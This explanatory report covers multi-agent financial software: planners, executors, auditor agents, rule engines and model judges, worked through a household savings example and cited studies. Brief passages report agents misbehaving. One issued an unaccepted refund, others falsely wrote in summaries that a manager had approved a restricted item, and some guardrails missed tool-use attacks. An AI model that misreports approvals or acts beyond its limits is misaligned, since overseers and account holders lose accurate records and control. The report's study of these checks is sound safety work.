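# Planner, executor and auditor agents in financial software: how they work and whether internal review catches errors

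## Background: a financial goal, several agents and a reviewer

Some financial software now divides a customer's goal among several AI agents. A planner breaks the goal into tasks, executors carry them out, and an auditor checks each payment, transfer or trade against the customer's rules before any money moves. The design copies banks and accounting departments, which have long tried to keep the person who prepares a payment from also approving it. This separation works partly because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time, but two language models might.

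### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue the text it receives. On its own, it produces only text, so products combine it with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

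An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through software tools. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate work to other agents. A chatbot can explain how to pay the rent, but an agent can make the payment itself. Scripps News' *Would you trust AI to control your money?* points out that an agent can also pay someone else's rent, even when no hacker is involved.

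The agent acts on outside systems through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name and the inputs it needs. A transfer function, for example, might need a source account, a destination, an amount and a date. To call a function, the model writes its name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model has no direct access to the bank account, so another program can hold its request while an auditor reviews it.

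### A household with five rules

Suppose a household has $9,500 in checking and $42,000 in savings, and wants $60,000 for a house deposit by June 2028. It gives the software five user rules, meaning limits or instructions from the account holder that every action must respect:

- R1: checking never falls below $8,000.
- R2: ask before moving more than $2,000.
- R3: pay only approved payees.
- R4: hold no more than 5% of investments in one company.
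- R5: nothing risky.

The savings account is $18,000 short of the target. Eighteen monthly transfers of $1,000, starting in January 2027, would close the gap, ignoring interest. Under R1, the household can move only $1,500 of the current checking balance now, so the rest has to come from future pay.

### One transfer, from goal to execution

The planner works first. It turns the goal into an ordered set of tasks: after each payday, move $1,000 from checking to savings; every three months, compare the savings balance with the target. Some designs don't let the planner carry out these tasks itself. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner-executor systems, the planner may read account data but may not call the transfer tool. It writes a structured plan that names the tool and its inputs, with at least one step for each promised outcome, and then stops. The instructions also bar it from asking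 the user questions. R2 requires such questions, so this household would need another component that could ask them.

The executor takes the first task and fills in whatever the plan left open, such as the exact date. The result is a proposed action, a fully specified transfer that nobody has sent yet.

The auditor judges the proposed action against the rules, while a component called the gate holds back the tool call until the required checks have passed. The auditor's decision, the verdict, can allow the action, flag it, block it or refer it to a person. Taking $1,000 from $9,500 leaves $8,500, so R1 holds. The amount is under $2,000, so R2 doesn't require a question. The savings account is on the household's list of approved payees, the transfer buys no shares, and few people would call a savings account risky. The auditor therefore allows the transfer, the gate releases the tool call,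 and the bank moves the money and returns a confirmation.

An orchestrator, which can be a program or an agent, assigns tasks, passes results along and decides what runs next. After the transfer, it records the new balance. When the next paycheck arrives, it starts the executor again.

If the amount were $1,800, the auditor should instead block the transfer. It would still fall under R2's threshold, so nobody would need to ask for approval, but it would leave $7,700 in checking and break R1. The orchestrator can then send the task back for a smaller amount.

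Real systems divide these jobs differently. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) puts planning inside the orchestrator, where a planning unit decides which tasks to do and in what order, and a policy unit sets constraints on how agents do them. In the paper's example of a lender assessing loan applications, worker agents extract the applicant's data and compute a preliminary credit score, and quality-assurance agents check the extracted data against compliance requirements.

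In *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications*, Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One describe a customer chatbot for car retail that does not make payments. A planner writes a plan and an evaluator judges it. Only a valid plan reaches the executor, and a bad one goes back for replanning. Reviewing the plan is a weaker safeguard for the household than reviewing each transfer. A reviewer could properly approve "$1,000 a month" in January, but if a car repair has reduced checking to $8,600 by March, the same $1,000 breaks R1, and only a check on that month's transfer would find the error.

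All the agents in the Capital One system run on the same model. They differ in their context, which includes each agent's memory, reference material and tools. "Planner" and "auditor" are therefore names for roles that can share a model, which matters a good deal for the auditor's independence.

### Two meanings of "audit"

An auditor agent screens an action before it happens. In accounting, by contrast, an audit usually examines records after the event, for example by comparing last year's payments with invoices and approvals and reporting what does not match.

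The two jobs need different evidence. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) separates what a firm must know before a financial action from what it must know afterwards. Beforehand, the firm needs to establish who is acting, under what authority, within which limits and with whose approval. Afterwards, it needs the payment system's response, the settlement reference, the fees and a reconciliation of the accounts. It needs both kinds of evidence because an unauthorised payment can still produce a receipt, and an approved payment can fail. For the household, the first would be a log entry showing that R1 held when the auditor allowed the transfer, and the second would be the bank statement at the end of the month.

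### Makers, checkers and the three lines

Having a second party check a payment comes from segregation of duties, the principle that no single person should control several phases of a transaction. The US government applies this principle to employee purchase cards. One person buys, another authorises payment, and other people certify the funds and review the transactions. A thief would need an accomplice, and more than one person has a chance to catch a mistake.

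Banks use the term maker-checker approval, or dual approval, for payments that one person (the maker) enters and a second (the checker) examines and releases. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), written for Citigroup's business customers, defends the practice on the ground that even clever, well-trained people make mistakes. Nacha (2023), which writes the rules for the US network of direct bank payments, says dual control began as a defence against fraud by insiders and is now also used against impostors and hijacked business email. In an agent system, the executor acts as the maker by preparing the payment, and the auditor acts as the checker by deciding whether to release it.

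Larger organisations also divide responsibilities using the three lines model. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) traces the written record to 2003, when Britain's financial regulator observed that many firms already used "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, formalised the model in 2013. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, referred to it in its 2015 governance principles. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020 and published its latest revision on July 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page.

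Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core of the model has barely changed. The first line is the managers and operating staff who own the risks and run the day-to-day controls. The second line is the specialist risk functions that advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the controls work and makes no management decisions.

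Despite its name, an auditor agent belongs in the first line. Gong and colleagues place their own software check there, as a preventive control that management owns, and keep internal audit as a separate duty. This makes sense because software that approves or blocks payments all day is part of operations, so it can't also give an independent opinion on how well they run. In a bank, the third line would examine the auditor agent along with everything else. A household has no third line, and the closest equivalent is an account holder who checks the statement to see whether the software followed the rules.

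### Why the check comes before the payment

A review after the fact can find a bad payment but may not recover the money, because many payments are final. The Atlanta Fed (2023) treats this finality as a benefit of instant payments, since the recipient can rely on the money at once. It is a problem for a sender who has made a mistake. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that the Federal Reserve, in its rule for its own instant-payment service, acknowledged that irrevocable payments can pose a challenge for the industry. Vixio also notes that US federal consumer protection law covers "unauthorised" transfers, but that a customer tricked by a scammer into authorising a payment cannot get a refund.

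Wire transfers raise the same worry. Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer," and wants a person to approve every trade or wire. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab go further and do not let outside AI agents move customers' money at all, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

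Official standards in public finance also favour checking first. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for federal managers, emphasises giving priority to preventive controls.

Not every action needs this much protection. If the software moves $1,000 too much from the household's checking to its own savings, the household can move it back, perhaps after paying an overdraft fee. The dangerous payment is the last one, when $60,000 goes to a third party for the house purchase. If the account number for that payment is wrong, a monthly review of the statement would be of little use.

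### The argument for an auditor

The case for adding an auditor rests on four premises.

1. A breach can be recognised. When a proposed action breaks a rule, the auditor has enough information, and a clear enough rule, to tell. R1 needs a current balance and a subtraction. R5 needs somebody to have settled what "risky" means.
2. The verdict binds the action. If the auditor blocks a transfer, the transfer does not happen, and the executor has no other route to the bank. The approval also has to cover the exact amount and recipient that the bank later receives. Gong and colleagues observe that segregation of duties does not secure this by itself, since it settles who may approve without tying the approval to one specific transaction.
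3. The auditor catches errors the executor misses. A reviewer that goes wrong on the same cases as the executor will approve the executor's mistakes, however carefully it appears to work.
4. The losses avoided exceed the costs. These include false rejections, where the auditor turns down an acceptable action, as well as delay and misplaced trust.

The fourth premise has a simple arithmetic form. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that break a rule, *c* the share of those that the auditor actually stops, and *L* the average loss when one gets through. Let *f* be the share of acceptable actions that the auditor wrongly rejects and *K* the cost of each such rejection. Write *D* for the cost of delay and *T* for the cost of misplaced trust, both averaged over all proposed actions. The auditor pays for itself when

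*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K* + *D* + *T*.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of proposed actions break a rule, the auditor stops half of them, and each one stopped would have cost the household $300. The auditor then prevents an average loss of $3.00 per proposed action. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the acceptable actions, and each rejection costs the household $10 in time and trouble, false rejections cost an average of $0.49 per proposed action. That leaves $2.51 to cover the costs of delay and misplaced trust.

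If any of the first three premises fails, *c* falls, which lowers the left side but leaves the costs on the right unchanged. An auditor that can't recognise a breach, or shares the executor's mistake about it, will approve an action it should have rejected, which is called a false acceptance. If the auditor's verdict isn't binding, the money can be sent even when the auditor correctly rejects the action.

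*T* is the hardest term to measure. An account holder who used to read every transfer may stop after an auditor has approved a few dozen, and errors they would have caught then go through.

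## How a financial objective is divided among agents

Before an auditor receives a proposed transfer, other agents have read the balances, listed the bills and chosen an amount. The auditor often sees only their results, so how a system divides the work affects which mistakes reach the auditor and how easy they are to spot.

### From the house deposit to a proposed transfer

Many planners write their plan as a task graph, which lists each task and the tasks that have to finish before it can start. These dependencies never run in a circle, since two tasks waiting for each other would wait forever.

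Suppose the household has made three transfers by April 2027. Savings stand at $45,000, and the April 1 paycheck has brought checking back up to $9,500. A $700 insurance premium is the only bill due before the next payday. The graph for that month's transfer could look like this:

| Task | Waits for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Read both balances | nothing | checking $9,500, savings $45,000 |
| B. List bills due before the next payday | nothing | insurance, $700, April 3 |
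| C. Work out the monthly target | A | $1,000 |
| D. Work out what checking can spare | A, B | $800 |
| E. Specify the transfer | C, D | $800 to savings, April 1 |
| F. Check the transfer against the rules | E | allow |
| G. Send the transfer | F | bank confirmation |

The orchestrator uses the middle column to schedule tasks. A and B can run at the same time, but D has to wait for both. In FinAgent Orchestration, the documentation of a trading system discussed below, either an event, such as a new price, or a clock can start the whole graph. The household needs both triggers, because the paycheck should start the transfer and the calendar should start the quarterly review of savings.

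Specialist agents do the tasks and return structured results, meaning data in named fields instead of prose. The result of D might contain the amount, the balance used to calculate it, the time of the bank's balance reading and the bills the agent subtracted. The amount is $9,500 − $700 − $8,000 = $800, where $9,500 is the balance, $700 is the bills and $8,000 is the floor that R1 sets for checking.

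The executor takes the smaller of the two amounts from C and D and fills in the accounts and the date. If a detail is missing, it has to ask or guess. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes research on this step, in which language models interpret incomplete trading instructions, request the missing details and produce a standard order.

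April's transfer falls $200 short of the target. The orchestrator can report this to the planner, which could add about $14 to each of the remaining 14 transfers.

### Four arrangements and one missed bill

Suppose task B goes wrong. The insurer charges once a year, and the agent listing the bills looked only at the last three months of payments, so it reports no bills. Checking appears to have $1,500 to spare. The executor proposes the full $1,000, and on April 3 the premium reduces the balance to $7,800, which breaks R1. Whether anything stops this depends partly on how the agents are connected.

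In a sequential pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before it. Every step after B is correct given its input, including the auditor's own subtraction ($9,500 − $1,000 = $8,500), so the result appears correct when it reaches the gate, despite the mistake. A person can inspect each stage of a pipeline and trace how a decision came about. But Hua and colleagues point out that a problem that surfaces late may not prompt the earlier agents to revise their work.

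Several agents can also work in parallel and have their results merged at the end. Suppose three agents estimate the spare cash and two of them find the premium. A majority vote gives the correct figure, $800, but an average gives $1,033, which allows the $1,000 transfer. If all three agents search the same three months, they all miss the premium and report $1,500, so their shared error can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

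A supervisor agent assigns tasks to worker agents, reads their results and can request more work. For example, it might detect that a list of household bills includes no annual ones. But its own mistakes spread widely. If it tells a worker to search only three months of payments, the search may miss annual bills, yet the supervisor has little reason to reject the result because the worker followed its instruction.

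The remaining arrangement is a loop, in which one agent criticises work and another redoes it until the critic accepts it or the attempts run out. Capital One's planner and evaluator form such a loop, as does an auditor whose rejection sends a transfer back for a smaller amount. A critic will probably find the premium if it has last year's statements, but if it sees only the same three months, it will probably accept the list in the first round, and extra rounds won't help.

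In the trading systems that Hua and colleagues reviewed, pipelines and loops were the most common structures and often appeared together. The systems relied heavily on merging several agents' outputs into one decision, which Hua and colleagues warn may lose detail. They also distinguish a manager agent, which chooses among other agents' recommendations, from an orchestrator, which controls what runs next, though one system can have both.

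### Who can stop an order

Most published designs trade shares or cryptocurrency, and few handle every step from goal to order. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), another survey, describes a general move towards modular designs with several roles. But Hua and colleagues find that trading agents still focus on predicting prices, and that systems that also build portfolios, place orders and control risk remain uncommon.

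*Orchestration Framework for Financial Agents* (Li, Grover and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more complete attempts, FinAgent, which is unrelated to an earlier trading agent of the same name. It assigns each part of a conventional automated trading system to a group of agents. Besides a planner and an orchestrator, it has data agents, which collect and clean prices. Alpha agents propose signals, which are patterns that might predict returns, and risk agents calculate exposures and set limits. Portfolio agents decide how much of each asset to hold, and execution agents place the orders. Backtest agents test strategies on past prices, and a memory agent stores the records. The paper also lists audit agents among the components.

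The orchestrator's messages are short and follow a fixed structure. Each one gives the task's identifier, the inputs and their format, a time limit and the number of retries allowed. The receiving group replies with a status, logs and the identifiers of its results. Long tables of numbers stay in files, and the messages carry only references to them.

As far as the paper describes them, the audit agents do not screen orders. In the bitcoin test, orders go out once the data, alpha, risk and portfolio checks have all passed, and the paper lists no audit check. After trading, evaluation agents verify the returns and losses and write a full log. Li and colleagues use "audit" in the accountant's sense of going back over such records. In the online documentation, FinAgent Orchestration's *Orchestration Framework* likewise lists groups for data, alpha, risk, portfolio, memory and transaction costs,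 but none for audit. The risk and portfolio agents therefore do most of the auditor's job of screening orders in FinAgent.

According to FinAgent Orchestration, the software can run a fixed pipeline that always includes the risk step. It can also put a manager agent in charge. That manager decides the order of operations and may call the risk agent as one of several tools, so it could presumably leave the risk agent out. The example code starts the alpha, risk and portfolio agents on the same model, GPT-4o, so a weakness in that model could affect both a trading signal and the check on it.

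*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) models its agents on the staff of a trading firm. Four analysts report on company accounts, social-media sentiment, news and price patterns. Two researchers, one optimistic and one pessimistic, then debate the reports until a facilitator picks the prevailing view. A trader proposes a trade, and three risk agents (one risk-seeking, one neutral, one conservative) discuss it. Finally, a fund manager approves the trade, may adjust it, and executes it. No later agent checks the adjusted version.

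*FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which seven types of analyst agent each handle one source of information, such as news, company filings or recordings of earnings calls, and a manager agent makes every trading decision alone. A risk-control component tracks the average of the worst 1% of daily results. When that average suddenly drops, the manager acts cautiously for the day. Between rounds of training, the component also compares more and less profitable runs and rewrites the manager's guidance.

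| System | Who settles the trade | Who reviews it first | How the review takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinAgent | portfolio agents | data, alpha, risk and portfolio checks | execution waits until all have passed |
| TradingAgents | trader | three risk agents, then the fund manager | the fund manager can adjust the trade before approving it |
| FinCon | manager | risk-control component | an alert makes the manager more cautious |

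FinCon's reviewer has less formal power than the reviewers in the other two systems, because it can't block a trade and only advises the agent it is supposed to restrain. But FinCon is the only one of the three whose published tests measure what happens without the reviewer.

### Profits as evidence

All three papers evaluate their systems mainly by profit in simulated trading on past prices. Profit is an indirect measure of how well a reviewer works, because a trade can make or lose money whether or not it follows the rules.

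Li and colleagues ran two tests, each starting with $100,000. In the first, FinAgent traded seven large US stocks on hourly data from April 24 to December 31, 2024. It returned 20.42%, against 16.60% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. However, splitting the money equally among the same seven stocks and rebalancing every week returned 47.46%. The equal split also had a better Sharpe ratio (3.37 against 2.63), which measures return relative to how much it fluctuates. FinAgent did better on its largest fall from a peak, which was 3.59%, compared with 16.21% for the equal split.

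The second test traded bitcoin from July 27 to August 13, 2025. FinAgent gained 8.39% while bitcoin rose 3.80%, but it made only 17 trades, too few to tell skill from luck. The language models only proposed signals, and a conventional statistical model predicted the next minute's return. Neither test compared FinAgent with a version that had fewer agents or no risk checks, and the authors leave experiments on the checks for future work.

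TradingAgents produced more striking results in an even shorter stock test, from January 1 to March 29, 2024. Xiao and colleagues report a gain of 26.62% on Apple shares, while buying and holding them lost 5.23%. The Sharpe ratio was 8.21, and they consider anything above 3 excellent. They rechecked the calculation and attributed the result to a period with few setbacks. The paper's annual return of 30.5% is hard to reconcile with the three-month gain, which would compound to more than 150% in a year. Every competitor was a simple trading rule or buy-and-hold, so the test can't show whether a team of agents did better than one agent would have.

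FinCon faced harder competition. Yu and colleagues compared it with several earlier trading agents running on the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2022 to June 2023, and FinCon earned the highest return on all eight stocks. They also switched off the daily risk alert in three cases:

| Test | Return with the alert | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.1% | −1.5% |
| NIO, a Chinese carmaker | 17.5% | −52.9% |
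| Three-stock portfolio | 113.8% | 14.7% |

These large differences are the strongest evidence for a separate risk role among the results for the three trading systems. But three cases are few, and the alert is a number that ordinary software calculates from recent losses. It gives the manager a warning from outside its own reasoning, which is different from asking a second language model to check the first one's work.

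Two surveys give reasons for caution about the whole field. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found some financial tests used short periods of rising prices or let test data leak into training. In *Agentic Trading* (2026), Xia, You and colleagues reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested in simulated or live markets, and found that only 47 of the papers explicitly stated transaction costs. They consider it unsettled whether coordination improves trading when every system has the same computing budget and information.

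### A comparison on equal budgets

Outside trading, one large study gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total allowance for reasoning, so a team could not win simply by doing more work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and working arrangement.

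In independent teams, agents worked in parallel, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams had a supervisor that assigned tasks and checked the results. In decentralized teams, agents challenged one another over several rounds, much as in a critic's loop. Hybrid teams had a supervisor and let the other agents talk to each other. The study did not test a plain sequential pipeline.

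One set of tasks, called Finance Agent, imitates the work of an entry-level analyst, such as researching a merger through news and company filings. It involves no payments or trades. Teams did much better than single agents on it:

| Arrangement | Finance tasks solved | Average turns per task, all six sets | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
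| Independent | about 55% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 60.9% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 44.3 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 63.1% | 27.7 | 4.4 |

The last column estimates how much extra computation coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work, so it does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues apply one estimate per arrangement to all six sets of tasks, so finance has no separate figure. The estimate also no longer predicted success once they accounted for other features of the teams. They define a simpler measure as well, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. For centralized teams on the finance tasks, that ratio is 0.57 (36.9% failures against 65.1%), so those teams failed less often than a single agent did.

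The independent teams had no review, yet they raised the score from 34.9% to about 55%. Adding a supervisor raised it by about 8 more points. Splitting up the research was therefore enough to produce roughly 70% of the centralized teams' improvement. The rest can't all be attributed to checking, because the supervisor also planned the work. Still, checking seems to have reduced factual errors. Teams whose members or supervisor cross-checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on the finance tasks, where the authors think structured numbers made verification easier.

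The same teams did worse than a single agent on other work. In PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team performed between 39% and 70% worse. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

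Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. But OpenAI's models, which scored 46.5% alone on the finance tasks, still rose to 79% in centralized teams. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models will pass 45% on more tasks alone, so the large gain in finance may well have shrunk since.

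In the main experiment, all the agents in a team ran on the same model. A small trial on web-browsing tasks mixed models of different strengths or from different developers. Mixed centralized teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model, while mixed decentralized teams did 2 points better. The trial measured overall success, not whether a different model makes a better checker.

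### When to divide, and what a handover loses

The April transfer is more like the Minecraft wall than the merger research, because it consists of a few short steps, most of which need the result of an earlier one. Giving each step to a separate agent is unlikely to make the answer more accurate. Other parts of the household's goal are easier to divide. For example, comparing the savings accounts of ten banks means reading ten unrelated sets of terms.

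Even there, adding agents eventually stops being worthwhile. Kim and colleagues found that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each agent had too little left for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of web development, puts the efficient number higher, at about eight agents. The amount of text each agent had to process was lowest at that number and rose beyond it. The difference probably reflects the tasks and the budgets, so neither number is a rule for financial software.

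Another reason to divide the work is control over what each agent can do, which accuracy scores don't measure. An agent that reads web pages may encounter false or hostile text, and it can do less damage if it has no access to the payment tool. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, advises keeping research separate from order routing and logging every tool call for later audit. For the household, this control is a better reason to have a separate executor than any gain in accuracy.

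Every division of the objective creates a handover, and the receiving agent learns only what the sender passes on. Xiao and colleagues compare long exchanges between agents to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as it is passed along. To avoid this, they have agents write structured reports to a shared record, from which others take what they need, and use free conversation only for debates. Later experiments have measured information loss between planners and executors.

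A goal can change as it passes between agents, even when every message arrives intact. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a manager agent might turn a target of a 15% annual return with 10% volatility into 60% shares, 30% bonds and 10% cash, and then turn the shares into 50 technology stocks in equal amounts. Each step sounds like a reasonable reading of the one before, but the original target didn't call for technology stocks, which tend to swing more than the market as a whole. An agent that receives only the last instruction can't see the 10% volatility limit it may be about to break. The survey recommends clear contracts between layers, stating what each one receives and must return, to keep the meaning from changing.

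*AlphaCrafter* (2026) replaces loosely worded prompts with programmed procedures, limits and explicit checks for each agent, and reports results that vary much less between runs and between models. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) argues that the software around the agents must preserve the conventions, timing and origin of data and calculations as they pass between steps. For instance, a balance without a timestamp could be from before or after payday.

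Some evidence suggests that a coordinator reduces omissions. In the study by Kim and colleagues, single agents failed to use information they already had, such as a fact from an earlier step, at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate was 8.3% in centralized teams, where a supervisor combined the agents' work, and 24.1% in independent teams. More communication did not always help. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated exchanges, misread messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of shared information at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

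A structured result can also lose information, because it preserves only what it has fields for. If the form for task D has a field for "spare cash" but none for the bills behind it, nothing in the result shows that the insurance premium was missed. The executor and the auditor both receive $1,500, in the right format and with no visible error. Adding a field for the bills would help a little, since an empty list might look odd. FinAgent's practice of sending references to the underlying files could help more, provided the auditor has permission to open them and does so. The auditor would need to look at a full year of bank statements to catch the mistake in April.

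## How a user's rules become checks

The household wrote its rules in ordinary English. Before the auditor can check a year of bank statements against one of them, somebody has to decide which figures the rule covers, where those figures come from and what counts as a breach. For some rules, two sensible people would disagree about these decisions.

### Four types of rule

Rules differ in what the auditor has to know before it can apply them:

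| Type | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | no single transfer above $2,000 | the proposed action |
| Cumulative limit | no more than $2,000 in one day | the action and a record of earlier ones |
| Outside fact | pay only approved payees | the action and evidence of who owns the receiving account |
| Standard | nothing risky | a judgement about what the account holder meant |

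Some of the household's rules don't fit into a single row. R1 resembles an exact limit but depends on future bills. R2 is an exact limit if it applies to each transfer, but a cumulative one if it applies to the day's total. Checking R4 requires the market value of every holding.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for AI agents in three benchmarks, covering customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. They judged that fixed code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%), and that 88 of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool call. The other 33 rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense, such as whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. A language model wrote the medical rules, so 74% is a rough guide.

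The results in *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) seem less encouraging. Of 43 requirements in an airline's policy, 29 depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results, so they can't be checked from the proposed call alone. Both studies used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and their results differ mostly because the code had different information. Hong and colleagues let the program show its own confirmation request and record the answer, so the code can check whether the customer consented. The compiled guards that Kang and colleagues tested received only the inputs to the call.

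A check may depend on the agent's earlier actions even when the rule doesn't involve a total. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tested guards verified with the proof checker Lean, 411 of the blocked calls came too early, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or looked up the record. Rules about money are probably easier to check than most of these, since a bank already records amounts, accounts and dates.

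### R1 as a formula

The obvious way to write R1 is

*B* − *a* ≥ 8,000,

where *B* is the checking balance and *a* is the amount about to leave it. As the missed insurance premium showed, this isn't enough, because it ignores bills that are about to arrive. A version that looks ahead to the next payday is

*B* − *U* − *O* − *a* ≥ 8,000.

Here *U* is the total of payments that the auditor has approved but the bank has not yet deducted from *B*, and *O* is the total of bills due before payday. For April, with no approved payments outstanding, the formula still gives $800.

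Each term needs its own data. *B* needs a timestamp. It also needs a definition, because many banks show both a current balance and an available balance that already subtracts pending card purchases. *U* needs a record that all executors share. If no bills are due and two executors each propose a $1,000 transfer at the same moment, either transfer alone leaves $8,500, but both together leave $7,500. *O* needs a complete list of bills.

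"Never" also promises more than an auditor can deliver. A card purchase can take checking below $8,000 without any agent proposing anything.

### Rule engines

A deterministic rule engine is ordinary software that applies fixed conditions and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It selects the rules for the type of action, fetches the data they need, evaluates each condition and combines the results. Usually, one failed condition blocks the action. An engine designed to be cautious refers the action to a person if a figure is missing or too old.

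Some trading systems already work this way. Hua and colleagues describe one that, before releasing an order, applies budgets for total exposure, waiting periods between trades and limits on slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one). They also warn that strict checks may block useful outputs that don't match the predefined requirements.

Code enforces a user's rules much more reliably than an instruction in the agent's prompt does. When Hong and colleagues put rules only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. Coded checks eliminated a large class of these breaches, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

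An engine typically errs by applying its conditions exactly in a case that nobody considered, and by allowing whatever they leave out. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example. Support agents with a coded refund limit of $500 received a request for more, which they were supposed to pass to a colleague. They issued no refund above $500 in 60 trials, although only one attempt tested the limit directly. In nine trials, however, the agent issued a smaller refund that the customer had not accepted. The limit allowed this, but a further rule requiring a record of the customer's acceptance would have forbidden it.

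### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that receives the text of the rules, the proposed action and some records, and writes a verdict. Its main attraction is that nobody has to code the rules first. It can also assess questions that fixed code handles badly, such as whether a customer's reply amounted to consent.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such judges err. The team, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, built 1,374 test episodes from rules such as limits on amounts, banned hours and dual approval. Half of the episodes contained a breach. Three off-the-shelf judges let through 10% to 17% of the episodes with a breach and wrongly blocked 5% to 19% of the harmless ones. A model that the team trained on similar cases let through about 8% and wrongly blocked 6% to 7%. The team kept only cases that an executable check could decide, so such a check could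 in principle catch the breaches the judges missed, once somebody had written the rule as code.

Because breaches are rare, even a low rate of wrong rejections can block more good payments than bad ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed payments break a rule, and a judge misses 10.5% of breaches and wrongly blocks 5.2% of harmless payments. Those are the best pair of rates among the three off-the-shelf judges. The judge would stop about 18 bad payments and reject about 51 good ones.

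Compiled code is not always the better checker, though. Kang and colleagues compared compiled guards with a model judge on 50 airline tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all four trials. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the compiled guards cut the success rate from 72% to 58%, largely by blocking legitimate changes to bookings, while a judge running on the same model raised it to 78%. However, only the judge could read the conversation. When the researchers hid the conversation from a judge running on GPT 5.4, no changes got through in 104 runs of tasks that required them. The information a checker can see seems to matter at least as much as whether the checker is code or a model.

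Calling a tool a "guardrail" doesn't guarantee that it catches violations either. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations. On attacks aimed at agents that use tools, it caught 54%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

A model judge typically errs by giving a plausible but false reason. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that correctly released one item and then released a restricted item that resembled it. In some of their summaries, the models wrote that a manager had approved the restricted item, when only the earlier item had been approved. A household's judge could similarly treat consent to one plumber's invoice as consent to the next. Unclear wording makes errors more likely. In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) observe that ambiguous policies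 make an agent that audits mortgage applicants' documents at the bank BMO prone to missing edge cases.

### Translating a rule once

A hybrid checker uses a model only at the start. The model turns the account holder's sentence into a formal rule, the account holder confirms it, and from then on code applies it to every action.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes the translation step in an in-car assistant. A model first sorts each clause into a type, such as a prohibition or a required confirmation, and attaches it to the tools it governs. A second pass specifies the data to fetch, the comparison to make and the threshold to use. For example, a rule about air conditioning becomes an instruction to fetch the window positions and act on any window whose value is above 20. For R1, the program would fetch the balance, the outstanding approvals and the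 bills, and compare the result with $8,000.

The assistant translates its policy into rules again at the start of every conversation. This is poorly suited to managing money because repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different rules, as *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) reports. *QuadSentinel* (2025) describes a system that translates the policy before it is put into use and lets experts correct the result. A household could also have its policy translated and corrected in advance, and repeat this only when it changes a rule.

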